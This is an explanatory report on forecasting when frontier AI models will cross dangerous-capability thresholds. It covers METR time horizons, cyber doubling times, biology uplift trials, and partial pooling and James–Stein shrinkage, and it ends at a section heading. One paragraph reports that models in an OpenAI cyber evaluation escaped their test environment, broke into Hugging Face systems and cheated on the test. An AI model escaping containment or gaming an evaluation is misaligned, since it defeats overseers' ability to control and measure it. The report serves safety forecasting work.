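# Pooling sparse dangerous-capability evaluations to forecast threshold crossings

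## Capability thresholds and the thin evidence about them

AI developers and some governments test new AI models for abilities that could help cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding work on a dangerous virus. Many developers have published safety policies that name levels of ability, or thresholds, at which they will add safeguards. Forecasting a threshold crossing means estimating from the test results so far when the best available model will reach such a level. Test results are scarce, so a forecast based on only one test tends to be very uncertain. Pooling is meant to reduce this uncertainty by fitting one statistical model to results from several areas of risk, so that the estimate for each area draws on data from the others.

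The areas of risk, or domains, are cyber, biology and autonomy, which means long independent work, including research on AI itself.

### What the tests yield

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would help cause serious harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a dangerous ability as one that "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Whether an ability meets this criterion depends on who is using the model, not just on how difficult the task is. A novice and a state laboratory start with different skills and equipment, so the same answer may help the novice a lot and the laboratory hardly at all.

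The simplest kind of result is a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' cyber capabilities with "narrow" tasks, each testing a specific skill at one of four difficulty levels, and with longer exercises on what it calls cyber ranges. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models managed apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and in 2025 began to complete expert-level ones, which typically require ten or more years of experience. Pass rates are easy to read but awkward to extrapolate, because they cannot go above 100% and a score of 40% on one set of tasks has no fixed relation to 40% on another.

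For autonomy the best-known measure avoids part of this problem by using human time as its unit. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks. The model's time horizon, in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the length of task, in that human time, at which the model succeeds with a stated probability, usually one half. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve for each model as

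log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes. A larger α means an abler model, and β sets how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At p = 0.8 the left side is log 4, about 1.39, and the horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). One model therefore has many time horizons, one for each level of reliability.

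GPT-4's 50% horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so its horizon is not a strict cutoff between success and failure.

In biology, the feared harm usually depends on a person doing laboratory work, so the natural measure is uplift, the difference between what people achieve with AI help and without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices worked on tasks that together model a viral reverse genetics workflow, the laboratory process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Some had language models and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.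 The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about three times in four.

Other biology measurements from around the same time gave very different results. METR (2026), in a post on the trial, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. CSIS also cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also compared novices with and without AI, on computer-based tasks. Exam questions, written plans and bench work all produce "biology results", but an excellent forecast of one could still be of little use in predicting the others. The bench trial also used models well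 behind today's, so its null result is weak evidence about how much current models help novices.

### Thresholds, and the value of knowing early

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a safety framework requires extra safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most describe thresholds that the company compares with its evaluation results to determine whether a model has crossed them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the term "enabling capability thresholds" in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) and reports that every member firm's framework identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Outside industry, *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international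 conference, describes risk thresholds as useful markers for intervention and notes that model evaluations often define them. Deciding from evaluation scores whether a model has crossed a threshold is a separate and harder problem.

Much current practice assesses existing models. One common method, which Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls a relative capability assessment, compares a new model with ones that evaluators have already tested. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older one, that is a reason to think it poses no greater risk. This method is sensible and takes few resources, but it doesn't forecast when a model will score higher.

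The date of a crossing matters because safeguards take months to prepare, and capabilities keep advancing in the meantime. Developers have to build and test filters that block dangerous requests, and secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, if a developer begins six months of preparation on the day a model reaches a threshold on that scale, the best models will handle tasks about 2.4 times as long by the time the safeguards are ready. AISI's estimate from only three months earlier, November 2025, was a doubling every 8 months, which gives a factor of 1.7. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well ahead of both trends.

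Sometimes even a test before release comes too late. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment. They exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The models used the capability during the evaluation meant to detect it. OpenAI therefore needed containment strong enough for those models before the test began, and it could have anticipated that need only by forecasting.

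Warning of a threshold crossing that is still years away also does some damage. It can prompt safeguards that take staff and money and can make a model less useful, and after a few such warnings people will learn to ignore the next one. Decision-makers need a probability for the crossing date, which is the date when the best available model first reaches the threshold, and grounds for trusting that probability.

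### Why there are so few data points

Autonomy is the capability with the best public record. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data covers 26 AIs on 228 tasks, in a series that METR first published in March 2025 and extended until May 2026. Twenty-six points is a short series for a forecast, and the effective number is probably smaller, because only a model that beats all its predecessors moves the crossing date, and successive models from one company share much of their design and training. The 228 tasks also fall into 79 families, and tasks in the same family tend to be similar in difficulty.

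More data points would require more frontier models (the most capable of their time) and more testing of each. METR's list of updates shows seven newly measured models between February and May 2026, but no measurements of Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Each evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. Staff first use a small set of practice tasks to work on elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools, computing budget and tuning that bring out a model's best performance. Then they launch six runs on each task in the main set, about a thousand runs in all, fix whatever breaks, and have several people check the runs flagged for cheating.

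Human comparisons require even more resources. METR typically collects about four timed attempts per task, but Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the tasks have no valid measured time and rely on a value supplied by an expert. Measured times are scarcest for long tasks, where they matter most. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. In biology, the bench trial took eight weeks of laboratory work with 153 people and gave forecasters a single comparison at a single date.

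Tests also become saturated over time, meaning that leading models score so near the maximum that the tests no longer separate them. The first sign is a very wide error bar. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a threshold were set at 24 hours, the model could, within that interval, already be far past it or still be more than two doublings short. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable.

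Adding new tasks can narrow capability estimates, but it makes the results harder to compare with earlier ones. After METR enlarged its test in January, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, but METR also found the trend somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. An analyst who wants one long series has to decide how to join results from the old and new tasks. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

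Combining results from different organizations is harder. Cyber has at least two public time-horizon trends. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, is for 80% reliability with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The safety research firm Lyptus Research used 50% reliability, a limit of two million tokens and ten human experts, and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Both trends show fast progress, but their horizons are not interchangeable, since changing the reliability level, token limit or set of tasks changes the horizon even for the same AI model.

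A 2026 literature search found eleven relevant uplift trials in biology, some in the laboratory and some on computers. They differ in participants, tasks and AI models, so they hardly form a series.

Some of the best evidence never becomes public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal information, then redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. Forecasters inside a company may therefore have far more evidence than those outside it.

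### Probabilities, and what pooling would have to improve

With so little data, a single predicted date is nearly useless, so the methods below work with ranges of possible values. Most are Bayesian. The analyst starts with a spread of plausible values for some unknown, such as the growth rate of a time horizon, and revises it using the data. The resulting posterior distribution assigns a probability to each range of values the unknown could take. A 90% credible interval is a range that holds 90% of that probability. It resembles the more familiar confidence interval, but a 90% confidence interval comes from a method that, over many repetitions, would produce intervals containing the true value 90% of the time.

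The biology trial shows why the distinction matters. Its main comparison found no significant difference, but a Bayesian analysis of intermediate steps put the probability that AI help had a positive effect at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The two results are compatible because getting further through a procedure is a different outcome from finishing it, and these probabilities are more useful to a forecaster than "not significant".

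A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so that about seven in ten of the events given a 70% chance occur. In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest software time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. A calibrated forecaster's 20th-to-80th percentile ranges should contain the true value about six times in ten. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she considered the forecast much too conservative. Yet the interval around that result, 5.3 to 66 hours, extends past both ends of her range, so the measurement alone is not enough to tell whether the model's time horizon was below, inside or above it. Even a precise result would not establish whether she is well calibrated, because that takes many forecasts with known outcomes.

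A separate trend fit uses only one evaluation's own results. Partial pooling instead estimates several groups together and moves each estimate toward their common mean, further when the group's own data are noisy. Analysts usually justify this by assuming exchangeability, which means that before seeing the data, they know nothing that distinguishes one group from another and could swap the groups' labels without changing any expectation. That is a strong assumption for cyber, biology and autonomy. CSIS, for example, expects cyber to move faster because the work is digital and training favours skills that are easy to check.

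The question is whether a model that shares information across domains can give earlier warnings and better-calibrated probabilities than a separate trend line for each test. It has to do both, because raising every probability increases lead time (the time between a warning and the crossing) but also causes false alarms.

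## Projecting each evaluation on its own

The usual way to forecast a crossing is to fit a trend line to the results of one evaluation and extend it to the threshold. A pooled model must forecast better than this line to justify its extra assumptions. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) introduced the best-known version of the method, which Lyptus Research later applied to cyber tasks. Biology does not yet have a comparable series of results to extend.

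### From task results to a crossing date

The calculation starts with a logistic (S-shaped) curve of success against task length, which METR fits separately to each AI model's record. The fit picks the 50% time horizon h and the steepness β that make the observed results most likely. METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so sixteen tasks from one family count as four. To get error bars, METR repeatedly draws random samples of the observed families, tasks and attempts, refits the curve to each sample and records how much h varies.

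A few results can move this curve a long way. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had a fitted horizon of only 59 minutes. It had failed every task between two and four hours, a range with only six samples, most of them from cybersecurity contests. Easy tasks can also distort the fit. When METR edited the record of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The edited record is strictly better, but without those failures the best-fitting curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

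Next comes an ordinary regression of the logarithm of the horizon on release date:

log₂ h = a + g x + error

Here x is the release date in months and g is the growth rate in doublings per month, so the doubling time is 1/g. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates are not used to fit the horizons themselves. The method therefore does not force the points onto a line, and the exponential growth is an observed regularity.

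If the threshold is a horizon of H and the best current model has a horizon of h₀, the number of months until the crossing is

T = (log₂ H − log₂ h₀) / g

or the distance in doublings times the doubling time. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A threshold of 200 hours, or five working weeks, would then be 2.9 doublings away, and the line would reach it in about ten months. With a doubling time of seven months it would take about twenty.

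Both the starting level and the growth rate are uncertain. If s₀ is the standard error of the current level, in doublings, and s_g is that of the growth rate, then the standard error of the crossing date is roughly

s_T ≈ (1/g) √(s₀² + T² s_g²)

An error in the level shifts the date by the same number of months at any distance from the threshold, while an error in the growth rate shifts it more for more distant thresholds. METR's intervals for a single model are often a factor of two in each direction, which makes s₀ about half a doubling. A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data from early 2026, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, put the doubling time at 4.3 months with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1, a standard error of about 8%. With those values, the level contributes about two months of error, and the growth rate contributes more only for thresholds over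 two years away. The formula treats the two errors as independent, but in a fitted line they tend to go together because an overestimate of the latest models raises both the level and the slope. The true uncertainty is therefore somewhat larger.

### METR's doubling times

The March 2025 paper put the doubling time at about seven months, using models going back to 2019. There were already signs of faster growth from 2024, but as *METR Time Horizons* recounts, they rested on six data points. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, METR published doubling times for both suites and for several starting dates:

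| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| All | 196 days | 197 days |
| Released since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The starting date changes the answer by about a factor of two. Using different tasks makes no difference over the whole period but shortens the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

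An analyst who thinks the growth rate has changed will want to drop the older models, but this makes the estimated slope much less precise. The standard error of a regression slope is s / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², where s is the scatter of the models around the line and the sum measures how widely their release dates are spread. If models come out at a steady pace, halving the period leaves half as many models over half the range of dates. The sum falls to an eighth, so the standard error rises by a factor of 2.8.

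There is decent evidence that the pace of progress did change. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a clear acceleration in several of the four capability metrics it examined, starting around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. *METR Time Horizons* put the faster pace at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of computing budgets. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate that METR reported in November 2026, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

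Cotra had to choose between these rates for her January 2026 forecast. The 2019–2025 trend implied a longest horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 hours in case recent growth was faster. After the Opus 4.6 result, she soon decided that her median was far too low, but it is close to the 27 hours that METR reported in November. METR had changed to harder tasks by then, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but their closeness is a reason not to rewrite a forecast because of one measurement near a test's ceiling.

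### Four curves through the same points

A straight line on a logarithmic scale is an assumption. The Bayesian reanalysis tested this assumption by fitting the horizons and the trend together in an item response model, which jointly estimates each AI's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes. The reanalysis fitted four curves for ability over time. The linear curve corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, and the quadratic to growth that keeps accelerating. A power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off.

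All four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out data differed by at most about six points, and their calibration on the existing results was nearly identical. Their forecasts were very different. These are the mean dates at which the 50% horizon reaches two levels, with 95% credible intervals:

| Curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
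| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |

The saturating curve almost never reaches either threshold. For both thresholds, the quadratic curve's mean date falls before the linear curve's 95% interval begins. An analyst who fits only the straight line and reports that interval therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty. If we weight the linear and quadratic curves equally and treat each interval as roughly normal, the difference between the curves accounts for slightly under 60% of the variance in the one-month date and over 70% in the 125-year date.

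METR defends the exponential because it fitted models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line in raw hours or a hyperbola did. It rejects the levelling-off curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings. These are good reasons to prefer an exponential to the alternatives METR tried, but they do little to distinguish it from a gently accelerating curve. In the comments on the reanalysis, METR staff suggested that the full record since 2019 would favour the linear curve or a power law that bends slightly upward. The author refitted all four curves with the older models included, and they still fitted about equally well. The longer record also had a visible kink, which none of the smooth curves fitted well.

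If the 2024 reasoning models caused a single jump in the growth rate, the right forecast extends the new, steeper line, but if growth is still accelerating, that line will predict threshold crossings too late. The fall in METR's published doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is compatible with both, since a fit that includes some slow early years will give shorter doubling times as those years drop out or carry less weight. The reanalysis also tried a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the author's prior assumption, so the data provided almost no information about it.

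### Eighty per cent of what?

A safety framework might reasonably require a success rate above 50%, and METR also publishes 80% horizons. These depend on how the analyst treats tasks that take humans the same time but differ in difficulty for an AI. The reanalysis distinguishes between typical and marginal horizons. The typical horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty. The marginal horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks of that length.

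Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task of average difficulty, which is 1.39 in log-odds. If half of all two-hour tasks are three log-odds units easier than average and half are three units harder, the model will complete 99% of the easy ones and 17% of the hard ones, or 58% overall. Its typical 80% horizon is then two hours, but its marginal 80% horizon is much shorter. More generally, if the difficulty of tasks of a given length is normally distributed with standard deviation s, overall success reaches 80% only when the log-odds on an average task are about 1.39 × √(1 + πs²/8). At 50%, the log-odds are zero and the two horizons are equal.

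The reanalysis found a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's figure of about 15. Its author concluded that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten, and at first described them as typical horizons. METR staff disagreed. Their curve uses every attempt at every task of a given length, so the spread in difficulty already flattens it and brings the resulting horizon closer to the marginal one. For the latest model in the data, which they took to be Claude Opus 4.5, they read the typical horizon as about 110 minutes and the marginal one as about 5, compared with METR's estimate of 42. The author withdrew the description but still doubted that a plain logistic fit could replace proper averaging over the tasks.

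A statistician who works with METR agreed that the marginal definition is the right one, but the statistician's own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for leading systems. They probably disagree because the reanalysis includes tasks that no human has completed under timed conditions when it measures the spread in difficulty, so every bad guess about a task's length makes that task look unusually hard or easy for AIs. This explanation seems plausible to methodologists on both sides. If it is right, the factor of ten is mostly a measurement error in the human times. Until someone settles the disagreement, the definition alone moves the date of a one-month horizon at 80% reliability from February 2029 to October 2030 under the linear curve, and by 11 months under the quadratic.

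### Errors in the human clock

METR's research note of March 2026 measured how noisy the task lengths are. About 80% of individual human attempts were within a factor of three of the task's best-estimate length, and about 80% of the expert guesses were within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimates, because the extreme values in a noisy list tend to be exaggerated. METR simulated adding more noise and extrapolated back to a suite with none. This suggested that correct lengths would lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though METR warns that the correction is itself very uncertain. It considers the small and somewhat arbitrary set of tasks a bigger problem. Leaving out the 34 tasks whose text is public lowered the same model's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because the model had scored high on five of them.

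Errors like these affect a trend less than a level. If every task length is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the slope of the log horizon doesn't change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, confirmed this by propagating the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current rate.

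The slope can be wrong when the error in recorded times changes with task length. If recorded times are proportional to the true time raised to a power k, the measured growth rate is k times the true one. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times on long tasks would be too short compared with those of ordinary professionals, so k would be below one and true horizons would be growing faster than the published trend.

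Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty for AIs rises with task length, and found almost no rise between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models' horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range around 2023 and 2024, so part of their growth in those years required little gain in ability. Horizons have grown even faster since then, over a range where difficulty rises more with length, so ability would have accelerated more than the plot of horizons suggests.

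In cyber, raising the token limit has shifted results by as much. When Lyptus raised its usual limit of two million tokens to ten million for GPT-5.3 Codex, the model's 50% horizon rose from about three hours to about ten and a half. This is roughly 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress on Lyptus's trend. A real attacker can use more tokens, so a crossing date forecast from results at the lower limit could be most of a year late even if the growth rate is right.

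### Which errors other domains could reduce

More data could most directly reduce noise in the estimated growth rate. If horizons in cyber and autonomy grow at similar rates, then results from one are evidence about the growth rate in the other, and an analyst could use a short recent period with less loss of precision. The gain would be smaller than the number of added points suggests, because most of them would come from the same frontier models, and a run of weak releases would flatten both trend lines at once.

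This kind of borrowing has already helped modestly within a single domain, in METR's data. The original method estimates a separate steepness β for each AI. When METR made all the AIs share one value, predictions for left-out task families improved on both of the error measures it used. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with twelve measures, and the shared value did better on eleven. The AIs probably do differ somewhat in steepness, but there were too few tasks to estimate the differences well, so separate estimates added more error through noise than they removed by allowing for those differences.

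Adding more domains would not by itself correct a wrong choice of curve. If cyber results cover the same few years and fit a straight line and an accelerating curve equally well, adding them will narrow the interval around each curve's predicted crossing date but not the gap between the two dates. An analyst who had chosen the wrong curve would become more confident in a wrong date. A domain with a longer record could help, but only if there were good reason to think the domains share a curve shape as well as a rate.

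Errors in task lengths pose a similar problem. Independent errors in two sets of human completion times would partly cancel in a shared growth rate, but a bias common to both would remain. METR thinks its times are probably too long as a measure of expert work, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does the equivalent job every day. A cyber evaluation that hires outside experts would probably have the same bias.

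A more precise estimate of the growth rate improves the forecast more when the threshold is further away. In the 200-hour example, the doubling time is 3.6 months, the level is known to within a factor of two, and the growth rate has an 8% error. The standard error of the crossing date is about 2.0 months, and halving the error in the growth rate would reduce it only to 1.9. For a threshold five years away, the same improvement would reduce it from 5.3 months to 3.1. The cyber record is shorter than METR's, so its growth rate is probably less certain, which leaves more room for improvement, even for fairly close thresholds.

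## Partial pooling: how one estimate draws on others

Statisticians have used partial pooling for decades on problems as different as batting averages and school coaching. Its use on AI evaluations is recent.

### The two-level model

The analyst starts with one growth rate per domain, taken from a separate trend fit. Call it y, in doublings a year, and call its standard error s. At the lower level of the model, y is the domain's true rate θ plus noise:

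y = θ + e, where e has standard deviation s

At the upper level, the true rates vary around a common mean:

θ = μ + u, where u has standard deviation τ

Both e and u follow normal distributions. The mean μ is the typical growth rate across domains, and τ is the spread of growth rates between domains. The model pools only the growth rates. Each domain keeps its own current level and distance to the threshold, so the tests don't need a common unit. However, a doubling must mean something comparable in each domain.

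Suppose for now that the analyst knows μ. A compromise between the domain's own result and the common mean is

μ + w(y − μ)

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the domain's own data. This estimate includes a fraction w of the noise in y, and it misses a fraction 1 − w of the true difference between the domain and the mean. The two errors are independent, so the expected squared error is

w²s² + (1 − w)²τ²

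A larger w increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest when ws² = (1 − w)τ², which gives

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

An estimate with s equal to τ therefore moves halfway to the common mean, and one with s twice as large as τ moves 80% of the way. This movement is called shrinkage. With the best w, the expected squared error is ws², which is always less than the s² of the separate fit. Bayes's rule gives the same estimate if both distributions are normal.

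No pooling and complete pooling are the extremes of this formula. No pooling sets w to 1 in every domain, which is right only if the spread τ is so large that one domain's rate doesn't help estimate another's. Complete pooling sets w to 0 and gives every domain the same rate, which is right only if τ is zero. A guide to Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, says that in partial pooling the analyst estimates how similar the units (here, domains) are.

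In practice the analyst doesn't know μ and estimates it as an average of the observed rates, weighting each by 1/(τ² + s²). The analyst must also estimate or assume a value for the spread τ, and the results can depend heavily on it. The example below fixes τ at 0.5.

### An invented example with three domains

The numbers in this example are made up. The estimated growth rates, in doublings a year, are 2.1 for cyber (standard error 0.3), 3.0 for autonomy (standard error 0.2) and 1.0 for biology (standard error 0.8). The first two rates are realistic, since they correspond to doubling times of 5.7 and 4 months. The biology rate represents a short, noisy series of a kind nobody has yet published.

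With τ at 0.5, the common mean is about 2.35. The table gives each growth rate with its standard error.

| Domain | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling | Weight w on own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 2.1 ± 0.3 | 2.65 ± 0.16 | 2.17 ± 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Autonomy | 3.0 ± 0.2 | 2.65 ± 0.16 | 2.91 ± 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Biology | 1.0 ± 0.8 | 2.65 ± 0.16 | 1.97 ± 0.50 | 0.28 |

Complete pooling gives the narrowest error bars, but they aren't credible here. If all three domains had the same growth rate, estimates this far apart would occur by chance only about one time in 200.

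Partial pooling hardly changes the estimates for cyber and autonomy, because their own data are good, but it moves biology's estimate most of the way to the common mean. If the analyst knew that mean exactly, using it alone to estimate biology's rate would give a typical error of 0.5, using biology's results alone would give 0.8, and the best mixture of the two would give 0.42. Having to estimate the mean from three domains raises the mixture's error to about 0.5. Biology's results also contribute a little to the common mean, so the total weights in its pooled rate are 39% biology, 33% autonomy and 28% cyber.

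Suppose biology is four doublings from its threshold. The crossing is 4.0 years away at 1.0 doublings a year and about 2.0 years away at 1.97, so the forecast time roughly halves without any new biology tests.

Across the whole range of dates, pooling removes the slow scenarios and barely changes the fastest ones. On its own data, biology's growth rate has a 95% interval from −0.6 to 2.6, so the crossing could come in as little as 1.6 years or never. After pooling, the interval for the rate is 1.0 to 2.9, and the crossing comes in 1.4 to 4.0 years. A developer already preparing for the early end of the range would gain little from pooling. But one that waits to prepare until a crossing within two years is reasonably likely would act much sooner, because pooling raises that probability from 11% to 48%.

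The earlier date from pooling isn't necessarily better. If biology's true rate is about 2, the pooled forecast gives two more years of warning than the separate fit. If the true rate is 1, the pooled forecast is a false alarm two years too early, and its 95% interval only just includes the truth. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the analyst can't use it to determine which is real.

The error bars may also be too narrow, because the formulas treat the noise in the three domains as independent. The cyber and autonomy series share many frontier models, so the standard error of the common mean is probably too small.

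### What James and Stein proved

A famous theorem supports shrinkage even when the quantities being estimated are unrelated. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, considered several independent normal observations, each with its own unknown mean and a noise variance of 1. The usual estimate of each mean is the observation itself. Stein found that with three or more means, another method has an expected total squared error that is never higher than the usual estimate's and sometimes lower. No such method exists for one or two means.

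In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a simple formula for one. If there are N observations and S is the sum of their squares, the new estimate of each mean is

(1 − (N − 2)/S) × the observation

The reason is that noise tends to make a set of observations more spread out around any fixed point than the true values are, so it helps to pull them in. Suppose we multiply every observation by 1 − c/S for some constant c. The expected total squared error, which was N, becomes

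N + (c² − 2c(N − 2)) × E(1/S)

where E(1/S) is the average value of 1/S. This is smallest at c = N − 2, where the saving is (N − 2)² × E(1/S). With two means the best c is zero, so there is nothing to gain by shrinking.

The theorem guarantees that for three or more means, the shrunk estimates have a lower expected total squared error than the unshrunk ones, whatever the true values are. The target can be any point chosen in advance, not only zero, but the size of the reduction depends on the choice. If every true value equals the target, the expected total error falls from N to 2, a reduction of 80% with ten means and a third with three. The reduction shrinks towards zero as the true values move away from the target, so a realistic target removes less error.

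This is weak support for pooling three risk domains, and the theorem doesn't cover the example above. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* explains that when the target is an average estimated from the same data, the constant N − 2 becomes N − 3 and the theorem requires at least four means. With three domains the constant is zero, so this version of the formula leaves every estimate unchanged. The example also has unequal standard errors, which the simple formula doesn't allow. The biology estimate moved so far because the analyst assumed that the true rates have a common distribution with a spread of 0.5. If that assumption is wrong, James and Stein's result doesn't guarantee that pooling improves the forecast.

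### Better in total, worse for some

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that each estimate improves. The same chapter reports a simulation with ten means, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and one at 4.00. Over a thousand runs, shrinkage reduced the average total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of all nine lower means, but for the mean at 4.00, the average squared error nearly doubled, from 1.08 to 2.04.

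The best-known demonstration of the method uses baseball. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) used 18 major league players' batting averages from their first 45 times at bat in the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. Because 45 attempts is a small sample, the formula put a weight of only 0.21 on a player's own record, close to the 0.28 for biology in the example. Shrinking the averages reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 on the scale they used. For 15 of the 18 players, the shrunken prediction was closer than the player's early average to the actual result.

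One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included as an unusually good hitter. He had hit .400 so far, the formula predicted .290, and he went on to hit .346. Anyone who followed baseball knew he didn't belong near the average, but the formula used only the 45 attempts. Thurman Munson, by contrast, started at .178 and went on to hit .316. The prediction of .244 was still far too low, but it was much closer than his early record.

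Efron and Morris calculated that, in the worst case, shrinkage can multiply the expected squared error for one of N estimates by about N/4. They recommended a compromise called limited translation, which applies the shrinkage formula but never moves an estimate by more than a fixed number of standard errors. With a limit of one standard error, Clemente's prediction becomes .334 and, according to the chapter, the method loses about 10% of its overall advantage. In the three-domain example, partial pooling moved the biology estimate by 1.2 standard errors. The same limit would stop it at 1.8 doublings a year, with a crossing in 2.2 years.

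Minimising total error may be the wrong goal for risk forecasts. Total error counts an error in biology's growth rate the same as an equal error in autonomy's, and an overestimate the same as an underestimate. A government that worries mainly about missing a biological threshold has little reason to accept a worse biology forecast in exchange for better ones elsewhere. To justify pooling, it would need some reason to think that pooling improves the biology estimate.

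Efron and Morris also extended the method to estimates with different amounts of noise, as AI evaluations have. Their data came from blood tests for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, on 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate had 29% more cases than expected, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. Shrinkage reduced its estimate to 3.5% above expected, and it fell from first place to twelfth. The next city was 21% above, with a standard error of only 4 points, and its estimate fell only to 19%. Shrinkage can reorder the estimates like this only when the noise is unequal. Pooling could therefore change an analyst's ranking of domains by growth rate.

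### Eight schools

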